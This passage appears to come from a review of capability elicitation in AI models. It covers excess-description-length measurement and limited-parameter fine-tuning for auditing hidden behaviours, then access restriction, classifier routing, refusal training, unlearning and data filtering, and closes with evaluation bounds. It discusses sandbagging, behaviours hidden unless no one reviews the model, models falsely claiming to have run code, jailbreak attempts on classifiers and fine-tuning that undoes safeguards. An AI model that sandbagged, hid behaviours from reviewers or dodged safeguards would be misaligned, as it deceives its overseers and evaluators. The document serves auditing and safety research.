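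Because scores keep rising with more training, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) concluded that the idea that models already know most of what fine-tuning brings out is incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that whether this idea holds depends on the target score. A small model called SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or 6 gigabytes. After its developers trained it further, a program of about 10,000 bits was enough to get close to the best score. But that training included GSM8K's practice problems, so it may have taught the model some of the skill as well as making the skill easier to reach.

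Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a number of bits below which an ability counts as already present. This seems right, but it leaves evaluators with a scale that has no cutoff between hidden and absent abilities.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as training that makes a behaviour more common when the model could already produce it within a realistic budget of attempts and searching. They call it creation when training brings a behaviour within that budget for the first time.

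Li and Liu point out that a dramatic improvement may come entirely from making rare answers common. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

*q*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/*β*),

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the original probability, *R* the reward and *β* the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer 1,000 times as often as the right one, and the right one earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. With *β* = 0.2, the wrong answer remains about 7 times as likely. With *β* = 0.1, the right answer becomes 22 times as likely as the wrong one. The model has gone from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, although it could have produced the right answer all along.

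An evaluator can check for this by sampling the original model a few thousand times before training it. If the right answer turns up more often than guessing would explain, training that makes it common counts as elicitation. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because it might have turned up with more samples. Li and Liu acknowledge that their boundary depends on the number of samples and that there is no single correct way to estimate it.

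### Counting the bits a model absorbs

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model learns from its training data that helps it on new data. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), comes from the theory of data compression.

If a model gives the correct answer probability *p*, the best code based on its predictions needs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to send that answer. This number is the model's loss on that answer. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits.

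Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same *n* questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical, and they use the updated model to encode the second answer. By the end, Alice has sent

MDL = Σ<sub>*i*=1</sub><sup>*n*</sup> ℓ(*θ*<sub>*i*−1</sub>; *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

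bits, where ℓ is the loss on question *x*<sub>*i*</sub> with answer *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *θ*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the model after training on the earlier examples. MDL stands for minimum description length. The model has not yet trained on an answer when Alice sends it, so it can't lower the cost by memorising that answer.

Not all of these bits taught the model something general. Even the finished model, *θ*\*, can't predict new answers perfectly, and its average loss on a separate test set, *L*<sub>test</sub>, measures what it still can't predict. Subtracting this for every example leaves

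EDL = MDL − *n* · *L*<sub>test</sub>(*θ*\*).

EDL is the total amount by which the model's losses during its first pass through the training data exceeded its final test loss. Anyone with the training log and a test set can calculate it.

Take two invented runs with 100 examples each. In both, the loss starts at 4 bits and the final test loss is 0.5 bits.

| | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before training on each example | 4, then 1, then 0.5 for the other 98 | falls evenly from 4 to 0.5 |
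| Sum of the losses | 54 bits | 225 bits |
| 100 × final test loss | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| EDL | 4 bits | 175 bits |

In both runs, the probability of the correct answer rises from about 6% to about 71%, so a test before and after training would not distinguish them. But the fast model needed only two examples, which suggests elicitation. It could probably do the task already, and the examples only had to show which task was meant. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies. One example is enough to show which kind of reply the user wants.

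The slow model was still improving near the end of the fine-tuning data. This suggests that fine-tuning was teaching it the task, as if the task consisted of many separate facts or steps to learn one by one.

A single example can sometimes provide a lot of information. Suppose a model considers eight rules for a yes-or-no task equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for the first question. A "yes" answer provides 3 bits and eliminates the other seven rules, while a "no" provides only about 0.2 bits. On average, a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit. The paper says that the average information an answer gives about the rule can exceed the uncertainty in the answer itself, which is mathematically impossible. Most fine-tuning examples have longer answers, so one example can easily provide many bits.

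Random answers show why EDL subtracts the final test loss. If the answers are random choices among 16 options, each takes about 4 bits to encode however long the model trains, and the final test loss is also 4 bits per answer. With 100 examples, EDL is 400 − 400 = 0. The model may have memorised all 100 answers, but none of them helps with new questions. A low EDL therefore suggests elicitation only if the model also became much better at the task.

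### How the amount of data changes the reading

A single EDL figure is hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes with more data. If fine-tuning is eliciting a capability the model already has, EDL per example should fall steadily. In the fast run, nearly all the information came from the first two examples, so adding more only divides the same 4 bits by a larger number.

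For teaching it should rise at first. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of *K* separate concepts, where each example shows one concept at random and seeing a concept once lowers the loss on it by Δ bits. EDL per example is then approximately

(*K*Δ/*n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) *e*<sup>−*n*/*K*</sup>],

which is highest when *n* is about 1.79 times *K*. The table compares the fast run, extended or cut short, with a task of 100 concepts worth 3.5 bits each.

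| Training examples | EDL per example, fast run | EDL per example, 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 179 | 0.02 bits | 1.04 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.004 bits | 0.35 bits |

After 10 examples, the second model knows only about 10 of the 100 concepts, so it does badly on most new questions. As it learns more concepts, each new one becomes useful across the whole test, until further examples mostly repeat what the model has seen.

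With 10 training examples, the elicited ability has the higher EDL per example. An evaluator with very little data could easily confuse a hidden capability with an absent one, and needs to train on datasets of several sizes to see whether EDL per example rises or falls as examples are added.

Learning an answer format can also be mistaken for elicitation. Suppose every answer in a training set has the form "The answer is X". The fixed words add 30 bits to the loss on the first example and nothing afterwards. X adds 4 bits every time, because the model gets no better at predicting it over the first 100 examples. The losses on those examples total 430 bits, the final test loss is 4 bits, and EDL is 30 bits. The loss drops from 34 bits to 4 after one example, as one would expect from elicitation, but the model has learned only a phrase. If it began to learn X after several hundred more examples,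 EDL per example would rise again, and an evaluator who stopped at 100 would miss it.

An existing ability can also look newly taught if the required format is very unfamiliar to the model, because fine-tuning then has to teach the format too. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

The slow run in the example may also be due to a learning rate that was too low. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the weights. A model that already has the ability but takes very small steps can show the same steady decline in its losses, and the same 175 bits. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL depends on the training method and advise keeping the method fixed when comparing tasks or models.

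An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities learns more from a low EDL than from a high one. If any sensible training method brings the model to a high score with only a few bits, the ability was easy to elicit. A high EDL with one method doesn't rule that out, because another method might need only a few bits.

### Testing the measure on language models

To check whether real networks behave this way, *Bits That Count* (2026) tests EDL on models from several families, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Reaching a comparable score by teaching a capability the model lacked took orders of magnitude more information. The locked models built by Greenblatt and colleagues fit this pattern, since they often recovered after one example.

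The strongest evidence comes from experiments that controlled what the model knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues, who preview these results in their theoretical paper, report that the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured EDL on a task that needed the skill. This preparation made the task look like elicitation rather than teaching, and reduced the amount of information involved by a factor of about 10 to 100. The difficulty of the task can't explain the difference, since only the model's earlier training had changed. Randomly shuffling the answers also brought EDL down to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

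The experiments also suggest how small an adapter can be before it does worse than full fine-tuning. Adapters fell behind in elicitation once EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter, while the threshold for teaching was above 1 bit per parameter. For an adapter with a million parameters, those thresholds are 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and more than a million bits for teaching.

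Storage capacity alone would not explain why the threshold depends on whether the skill is new, because an adapter would fill up at the same point in both cases. Parameters can also store far more than these thresholds. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning stored about 3.95 bits per parameter, at least 40 times the limit for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis of the thresholds remains an open question, so for now the thresholds are observations about the models and tasks in these experiments.

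Real tasks will often be less clear-cut than multiplication. Writing a working exploit might require programming skill that the model has, a fact about one piece of software that it lacks, and a format it has never seen. EDL adds all three together. Like other methods that fine-tune on examples, it also needs correct answers, which an evaluator may not want to write down for a dangerous ability. It would need further development to cover reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models.

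### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues, including Donoway, use the same contrast to look for hidden behaviours. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but update only a small random share of its parameters. If the model already has that tendency, this small update should bring it out. If it doesn't, fine-tuning should have to update more parameters or run for longer.

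They train for 100 steps, have another model score answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 100 for how strongly they show the behaviour, and calculate

*R*(*p*) = score after updating a share *p* / score after updating everything.

For larger models, "everything" means all of an adapter's parameters, so 5% means 5% of the adapter, which is a much smaller share of the whole system.

A value of *R* means little by itself, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. Kane and colleagues therefore compare it with controls, in which they fine-tune a different model on the same examples or the same model on examples of a different behaviour.

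They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for the three behaviours from the earlier prompt search, which had found only false claims to have run code. After they updated 5% of the adapter, *R* was 0.64 for these false claims (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for lashing out and recommending hard drugs. Lashing out first appeared at 10% (*R* = 0.24) and recommending hard drugs at 15% (*R* = 0.11).

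If the share is too small, the model learns nothing and all three behaviours score about zero. If it is too large, fine-tuning can teach the model almost anything in the examples, whether or not the model already tended that way. At 100%, *R* equals 1 for every behaviour by definition. The test is informative only at intermediate shares, where training can strengthen an existing tendency but can't yet create a new one.

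The share of parameters that best reveals a behaviour varies with the behaviour and the model. Kane and colleagues gave five small models hidden behaviours, and the difference from the control models was usually greatest at 3% to 10% of parameters. For laziness, defined as leaving a task half finished, it was greatest at 10% to 50%. Google's Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress after several failed turns, differed most clearly from two other models at 15% to 25%. An auditor who tried only 5% could miss a behaviour, so testing a series of shares and comparing the whole curves is safer.

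Limited-parameter fine-tuning found some behaviours that prompting had missed. The five small models misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Without such a prompt, ten kinds of prompting attack produced the bad behaviour about as often in these models as in their controls. Fine-tuning distinguished all five models from their controls. It also distinguished seven models built by other researchers from the ordinary model they came from, using examples merely related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues had selected those seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly, so these may have been easier cases.

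### What a fast or slow response means

The experiments on Gemma show that the method measures tendency, not ability. Kane and colleagues compared distress with two harmless behaviours, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. At 5%, *R* was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for the other two, though Gemma can presumably do both when a user asks. A zero at 5% therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, and an evaluator who assumed it did could be badly wrong about a dangerous skill.

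Distress was also partly visible before any fine-tuning, when Gemma scored 15 out of 100 for it and 0 for the other two behaviours. *R* looks high partly because Gemma's distress score with the whole adapter fell during training, from a peak of 61 after 20 steps to 39 by step 100. The 5% run ended at 35, which is 90% of 39 but only 57% of 61.

The Qwen result has other possible explanations too. Qwen may have been slow to learn the two control behaviours because developers had already trained it to be polite and to refuse to promote drugs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples of invented code execution and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the others, so some of the difference may come from how easy each model's style was to imitate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored the answers, declined to score 8.6% of those in the hard-drugs test, and Kane and colleagues left these out of the averages. If it declined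 the most blatant answers most often, the score for that behaviour is too low.

The agreement with the prompt search is encouraging, but a random ranking of three behaviours would put the right one first a third of the time. The matched-pair experiments are better evidence, because the two models in each pair differed mainly in whether they had the hidden behaviour.

An auditor would rarely have a matched model without the behaviour. To simulate this, Kane and colleagues trained each of their five small models on all five sets of examples, with no clean model for comparison. At 5%, four of the models responded most strongly to examples of their own behaviour. The fifth, which was secretly lazy, learned laziness poorly, as did the other four. An auditor using that setting without a clean copy of the model would probably have passed the lazy one.

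Kane and colleagues state that they have not tested the method in a realistic audit against other techniques, and that they don't know how often it gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. If an auditor tested a model for 200 behaviours, of which it had two, and the method raised a false alarm for 5% of the others, the auditor would get about 10 false alarms and at most two real ones. Each alarm would also be hard to check, because the method doesn't reveal which prompts trigger the behaviour in ordinary use. The auditor also has to write examples of each behaviour in advance, so the method can't find one that nobody has thought to look for.

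## Hiding, restricting and removing capabilities

When a provider knows about an ability that it doesn't want the public to use, it can restrict access to the ability, train the network not to show it, try to remove it from the finished network, or withhold the training material that teaches it. Restricting access leaves the whole ability in the weights, while withholding the material should ideally leave none of it. Companies and researchers tried all four methods on hacking and biology abilities in 2025 and 2026, with quite different results.

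### Deciding who gets the model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave only a group of technology and security companies access to a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model at the time. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Under the programme, called Project Glasswing, the companies used the model to look for flaws in their own software.

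Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations had access at first, and that by the start of June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 more organisations, many of them suppliers to power, water and healthcare systems. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

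Restricting access leaves the network unchanged, so anyone who obtains a partner's account can use the full capability. The restriction also loses its value once other companies have comparable models. Anthropic expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It therefore presented the programme as a way to give defenders a head start, but a small one. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had been offered them.

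### Sending some requests to a weaker model

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On June 9, it judged that its safeguards were now strong enough and released Claude Fable 5. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had limited such a model to a handful of organisations less than three months earlier.

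Fable 5 is the same network as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners on the same day, but the system around it is different. Separate AI programs called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. When a classifier detects one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that in the rest Fable 5 performed essentially like Mythos 5.

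Testing Fable 5 on hacking therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on their testing, reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks and that Mythos 5 performs far better.

The classifiers did well in early tests. When Anthropic set them to block requests instead of passing them to Opus, Fable 5 made no progress on any of the hacking tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to get around the classifiers. Outsiders working for a reward did try, for more than 1,000 hours, and found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. If every hour had the same small chance of success, then by the 3/*N* rule the highest plausible rate is about one success per 330 hours. Determined attackers could spend far longer trying. Britain's AI Security Institute had also made progress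 towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic does not expect to prevent such methods completely, but hopes to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them. To help catch them, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

Broad classifiers inevitably catch many harmless requests. If one session in 10,000 were an attempt at serious misuse (an invented figure), and the classifiers caught every attempt and reacted in 5% of sessions, 499 of every 500 sessions in which they reacted would be harmless. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the cybersecurity classifiers would step in about 60% less often per session. Part of that drop came from a rule change rather than better detection, because Anthropic now let the public model look for software flaws. It still sent the Opus models requests to write exploits,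 carry out test attacks on a network or search compiled programs for flaws.

Routing can also lower scores on tests that are not mainly about hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while the same network scored 60.9% under Mythos 5.1's looser safeguards.

The weaker model also doesn't stay weak for long. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed scores on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6%, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use, scored 61.7%. The Opus models now need strong safeguards too, and security teams must also apply to use their advanced hacking abilities.

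### Training a model to refuse

Fable's classifiers are outside the network, whereas refusal training changes the network's weights, so any copy of the weights keeps the refusals. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, which has looser classifiers than Fable 5.1, still refused malicious requests to a coding agent about as often as Opus 5 did.

Refusal training changes when a model uses an ability and probably leaves most of the ability in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds only a thin "wrapper". It also reports that other researchers could consistently undo protections added after the main training, even those designed to resist tampering, with several hundred steps of further training or fewer.

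How well refusals work in ordinary use depends on the provider. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploit development or other offensive hacking. By contrast, one of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful requests about cyberattacks, with or without one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, Fable 5 had classifiers as well as refusal training, and each test of it consisted of a single message.

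### Trying to make a finished model forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a trained model's knowledge of one subject and keep the rest. Debloating can remove a feature from a program by deleting its code, but a neural network has no separate code for a subject such as virology.

Circuit breaking, which Hofstätter and colleagues used to build their hardest locks, can also serve this purpose. The developer trains the network to disrupt its internal values on text about the unwanted subject but keep them close to the originals on harmless text. Che and colleagues (2025) tested such methods by modifying the models as well as asking them questions, and found that circuit breaking resisted tampering best. O'Brien and colleagues therefore chose it as their baseline.

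In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, circuit breaking considerably lowered scores on the biology questions in WMDP, which cover facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. It had little effect on scores in other subjects. An evaluator who ran only these tests might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles chosen as harmless, unrelated text, and the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off. The model could hardly have learned the answers from that text, so circuit breaking must have suppressed the knowledge without removing it, much as a password lock does. Customers could also undo the protection by accident, because companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents.

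Other unlearning methods have similar problems. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method, TAR, partly because two groups, including Che and colleagues, had found that it did not resist fine-tuning well, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. In their review of the field, O'Brien and colleagues describe existing unlearning methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and hard to evaluate.

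### Leaving the material out of training

If further training can bring back anything a network has learned, it may be safer never to teach it unwanted capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch.

1. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subject.
2. A program searched all the training text for these terms and flagged every document that contained at least two.
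3. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training and 9.4% of those in a final stage with more specialised text.
4. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and let almost half of them back in.

The classifier added less than 1% to the training computation. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so differences between the filtered models and the others are not due to the amount of training data.

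A model can score above chance on multiple-choice questions without the relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer to WMDP biology questions gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which they presented each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also worked on multiple-choice questions, but slightly less well than circuit breaking.

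The filtered models did not improve on the biology questions after fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, in contrast, often recovered their hidden capabilities after a single example. By comparison, the filtered models behaved as if they lacked the knowledge and would have to be taught it.

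Each of those fine-tuning runs took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would fare against a well-funded group. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one answered half of the original WMDP biology questions correctly. Larger models may be able to infer some of the missing facts from related ones.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and put each summary before its question. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Models with circuit breaking did badly even though the summary contained the answer, so the two methods cover different weaknesses, and models with both resisted most of the attacks better than models with only one. But no combination of methods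 withstood fine-tuning and the open-book test together. The researchers add that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model's help.

In one extension, the researchers had Claude rewrite the scientific documents that had supplied the key terms to contain false information, because they expected a model trained on errors to be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This often backfired, raising the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

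### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried something similar on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about 400 times as large. It announced the model in October 2026, and the weights became public in November. During training, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

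Moonshot also trained a version without the removals, so their effect can be measured. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

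| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The new model gained 47.7 points over K3 with the removals and would have gained 57.2 without them, so about 83% of the improvement did not depend on the material Moonshot removed. Allowing three attempts at each task may hide part of the removals' effect. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores of 90.5% without the removals and 81.0% with them would correspond to about 54% and 43% in a single attempt. Even so, the released model is much better at hacking than K3.

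This is probably because exploiting a flaw draws mostly on general skills. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with unexpected input, write a small program, run it and find out why it failed. Fixing bugs takes the same skills, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Removing texts about hacking takes away some known tricks and some practice, but a good programmer can rediscover many of the tricks. By contrast, the biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* mostly ask for particular facts, which a model can't easily work out if it has never read them.

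However, biology involves more than knowing facts. Anthropic had its models predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The Mythos models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained its models for this task.

The two experiments also differ in when the filtering happened, which may explain part of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model started with everything K3 had learned, including how to solve a third of the test. Separating the two explanations would require training a large model from scratch on programming without any security material, then testing it on exploits.

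Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*), not to remove the ability entirely. According to Maier, the company places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A reduction of 9.5 points may well be enough to meet that standard, but the standard would allow any level of hacking ability as long as some closed model was better.

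### After the weights are public

Staged access, routing and filters all depend on the provider running the model on its own computers. People who download the weights face only the limits trained into the model, and they can change those too.

A provider that gives up control of access to a model loses the ability to switch it off, which Anthropic used in June 2026. On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company responded by switching both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's understanding that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor,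 already known flaws that other public models could also find. It later restored access.

Moonshot could not carry out a similar order for K3.1 Pro now, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Baptista points out that the developer of an open-weight model is also less able to monitor how people use it or to update its safeguards. Anthropic loosened Fable's classifiers at least twice within about three months of launch, and could have tightened them just as easily if someone had found a new way to bring out a dangerous ability.

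A company that releases weights therefore has to predict what others will elicit with better harnesses, larger budgets and fine-tuning. The 81% score measures what the model could do in Moonshot's own setup in October. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the puzzle games rose by more than 30 points with a different harness, and nobody can rule out a similar jump on a hacking test.

An ability can spread even when the model's weights are secret. Competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation, and release the result without safeguards. To make this harder, Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation and still keep the model's record of its thinking. Anthropic expects the change to disrupt a small number of customers' software once it applies to all accounts.

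Open weights also have security advantages. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. An organisation that runs the model itself doesn't need a provider's approval, and no provider can switch the model off during a repair. Much of the research on hidden capabilities, including *Deep Ignorance*, also depends on having the weights.

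### The cost to defenders and scientists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. This drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The classifier still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development.

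These subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A classifier given only the request can't easily distinguish such a project from an attempt to make a poison.

Restricting a model may deprive outside researchers of considerable benefits. Anthropic's protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 sped up parts of their work about tenfold, and nine of the 14 targets they tried yielded strong drug candidates. Most outside researchers could not use the model, and when Anthropic expanded its support for scientists, most biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models. The company had enrolled the first participants in a programme that gives vetted life scientists access to the Mythos models, but in September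 these models were open only to a set of American organisations.

However, the provider of a hosted model can give different users different access. Fable and Mythos are one network with two sets of safeguards, so Anthropic can give a hospital's security team capabilities that it withholds from strangers. By contrast, a company that leaves material out of training removes the ability for everyone, so K3.1 Pro's 9.5-point shortfall affects both thieves and engineers who want to check whether a flaw in their company's software is exploitable.

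O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches. A provider could train a model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. This relies on the weakness they found in the open-book test, that a filtered model can use facts it never learned. It would work only for a hosted model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can supply their own documents.

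## What an evaluation of one surface can and cannot show

Anthropic's hacking tests gave opposite results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same neural network. Both results can be right because the Fable result shows what a member of the public could get without trying to defeat the safeguards, while the Mythos result shows what the network can do for a vetted partner.

A success shows that an ability exists, provided the success was genuine. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) list signs that a model has memorised a task, such as quoting a known solution at length or writing a complete program in one go when the task normally takes several rounds of debugging. A scoring bug can also make a wrong answer count as a success. But METR wants evaluators to collect specific evidence before they discard a high score, because a company could otherwise make its model look safer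 by dismissing inconvenient successes.

A failure means only that this test, on this surface and with this much effort, did not bring out the ability. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Call that chance *s*, and let *p* be the probability the evaluator gave to the ability before the test. If the test never finds an ability that isn't there, the probability after a failure is

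*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the model fails a quick chat test that had a 20% chance of revealing the ability if present, the probability is still 44%. If it instead fails a thorough test with a 95% chance of revealing it, the probability drops to about 5%.

If each quick test had an independent 20% chance of revealing the capability, five failures would lower the probability that the model has it to about 25%. But if the model fails because the chat product can't run code, the fifth test will fail for the same reason as the first, and the evaluator's estimate should stay near 44%.

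Nobody knows *s* for an ordinary model. METR suggests, but does not require, running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model to check whether the lock changes the final score.

### Which tests support which claims

An evaluator might want to make at least four claims about a dangerous ability. The table shows which of them a failed search supports. "Yes" means good evidence, not proof.

| Where the search failed | Ordinary users won't meet the ability | Developers can't build a system that has it | A well-funded misuser can't reach it | It stays out of reach after release of the weights |
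|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product, with standard settings and typical questions | Yes | No | No | No |
| The API, with good tools, a large budget and safeguards on | Yes | Yes, if customers can't fine-tune | No | No |
| A helpful-only version in the best available harness | Yes | Yes, if customers can't fine-tune | Yes, if the misuser can't fine-tune or steal the model | No |
| The weights, with fine-tuning for the task and the best available harness | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the misuser is no more capable than the testers | Only for methods known at the time |

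The lower rows support the claim about ordinary users only if the test included everything the product offers. An API test without web search doesn't cover a chat product that has it.

A capability that evaluators find through limited access is also available to people with more access, but the reverse may not be true. If an ordinary user can get a working exploit from the chat product, a well-funded misuser can too. An exploit that evaluators get only after fine-tuning the weights is a strong reason not to release the weights, but ordinary users may never come across the ability.

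Only the first kind of test can show how often users encounter a behaviour. For example, Claude Haiku's flattery was about twice as common in chat as through the API.

### Strong tests as upper bounds

Evaluators can't try everything a misuser might try. The last two rows of the table therefore rely on a bounding argument. If skilled people try hard to get something dangerous out of a model and fail, less skilled people will probably fail too.

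*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines the assumptions behind this argument. It defines a capability evaluation as a four-step procedure that produces an upper limit on how badly a given model could score on some measure of risk in a given setting.

1. Choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.
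2. Build a test task that resembles the dangerous one, or contains easier parts of it.
3. Get the best performance possible on that task.
4. Estimate from the result what could happen in real use.

The third step has to cover two threats, one of which is a person who improves the model with a harness or fine-tuning. To estimate the most that such people could do, the developer hires a team to stand in for them and compares the team's skill and labour with theirs. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try and are more skilled on average.

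The comparison holds only while the setting stays the same. If outsiders publish a better way to fine-tune models, the contractors have to repeat their test with it. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can do this and restrict the model if the new result is worse. Once a developer releases the weights, the opponents include anyone who later improves the model. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can find a team to stand in for the whole machine learning research community.

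The other threat is that the model does worse in the test than it would in real use. Even a skilled red team can't rule this out, because a model might hold back however well the team prompts it. Redwood Research discusses two ways to deal with this problem.

### Prompting a model without refusals

With the first method, the developer trains a helpful-only model and prompts it to do its best. This is convenient because the developer can use the same model for many tests.

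The argument for it starts with reasons why a model might underperform. The model might be averse to causing harm, imitate what a human would write instead of working out the best answer, or sandbag. Training the model to be helpful removes the habits that show up during that training. For example, if the developer includes some dangerous tasks, an aversion to harm will appear often enough for the training to correct it.

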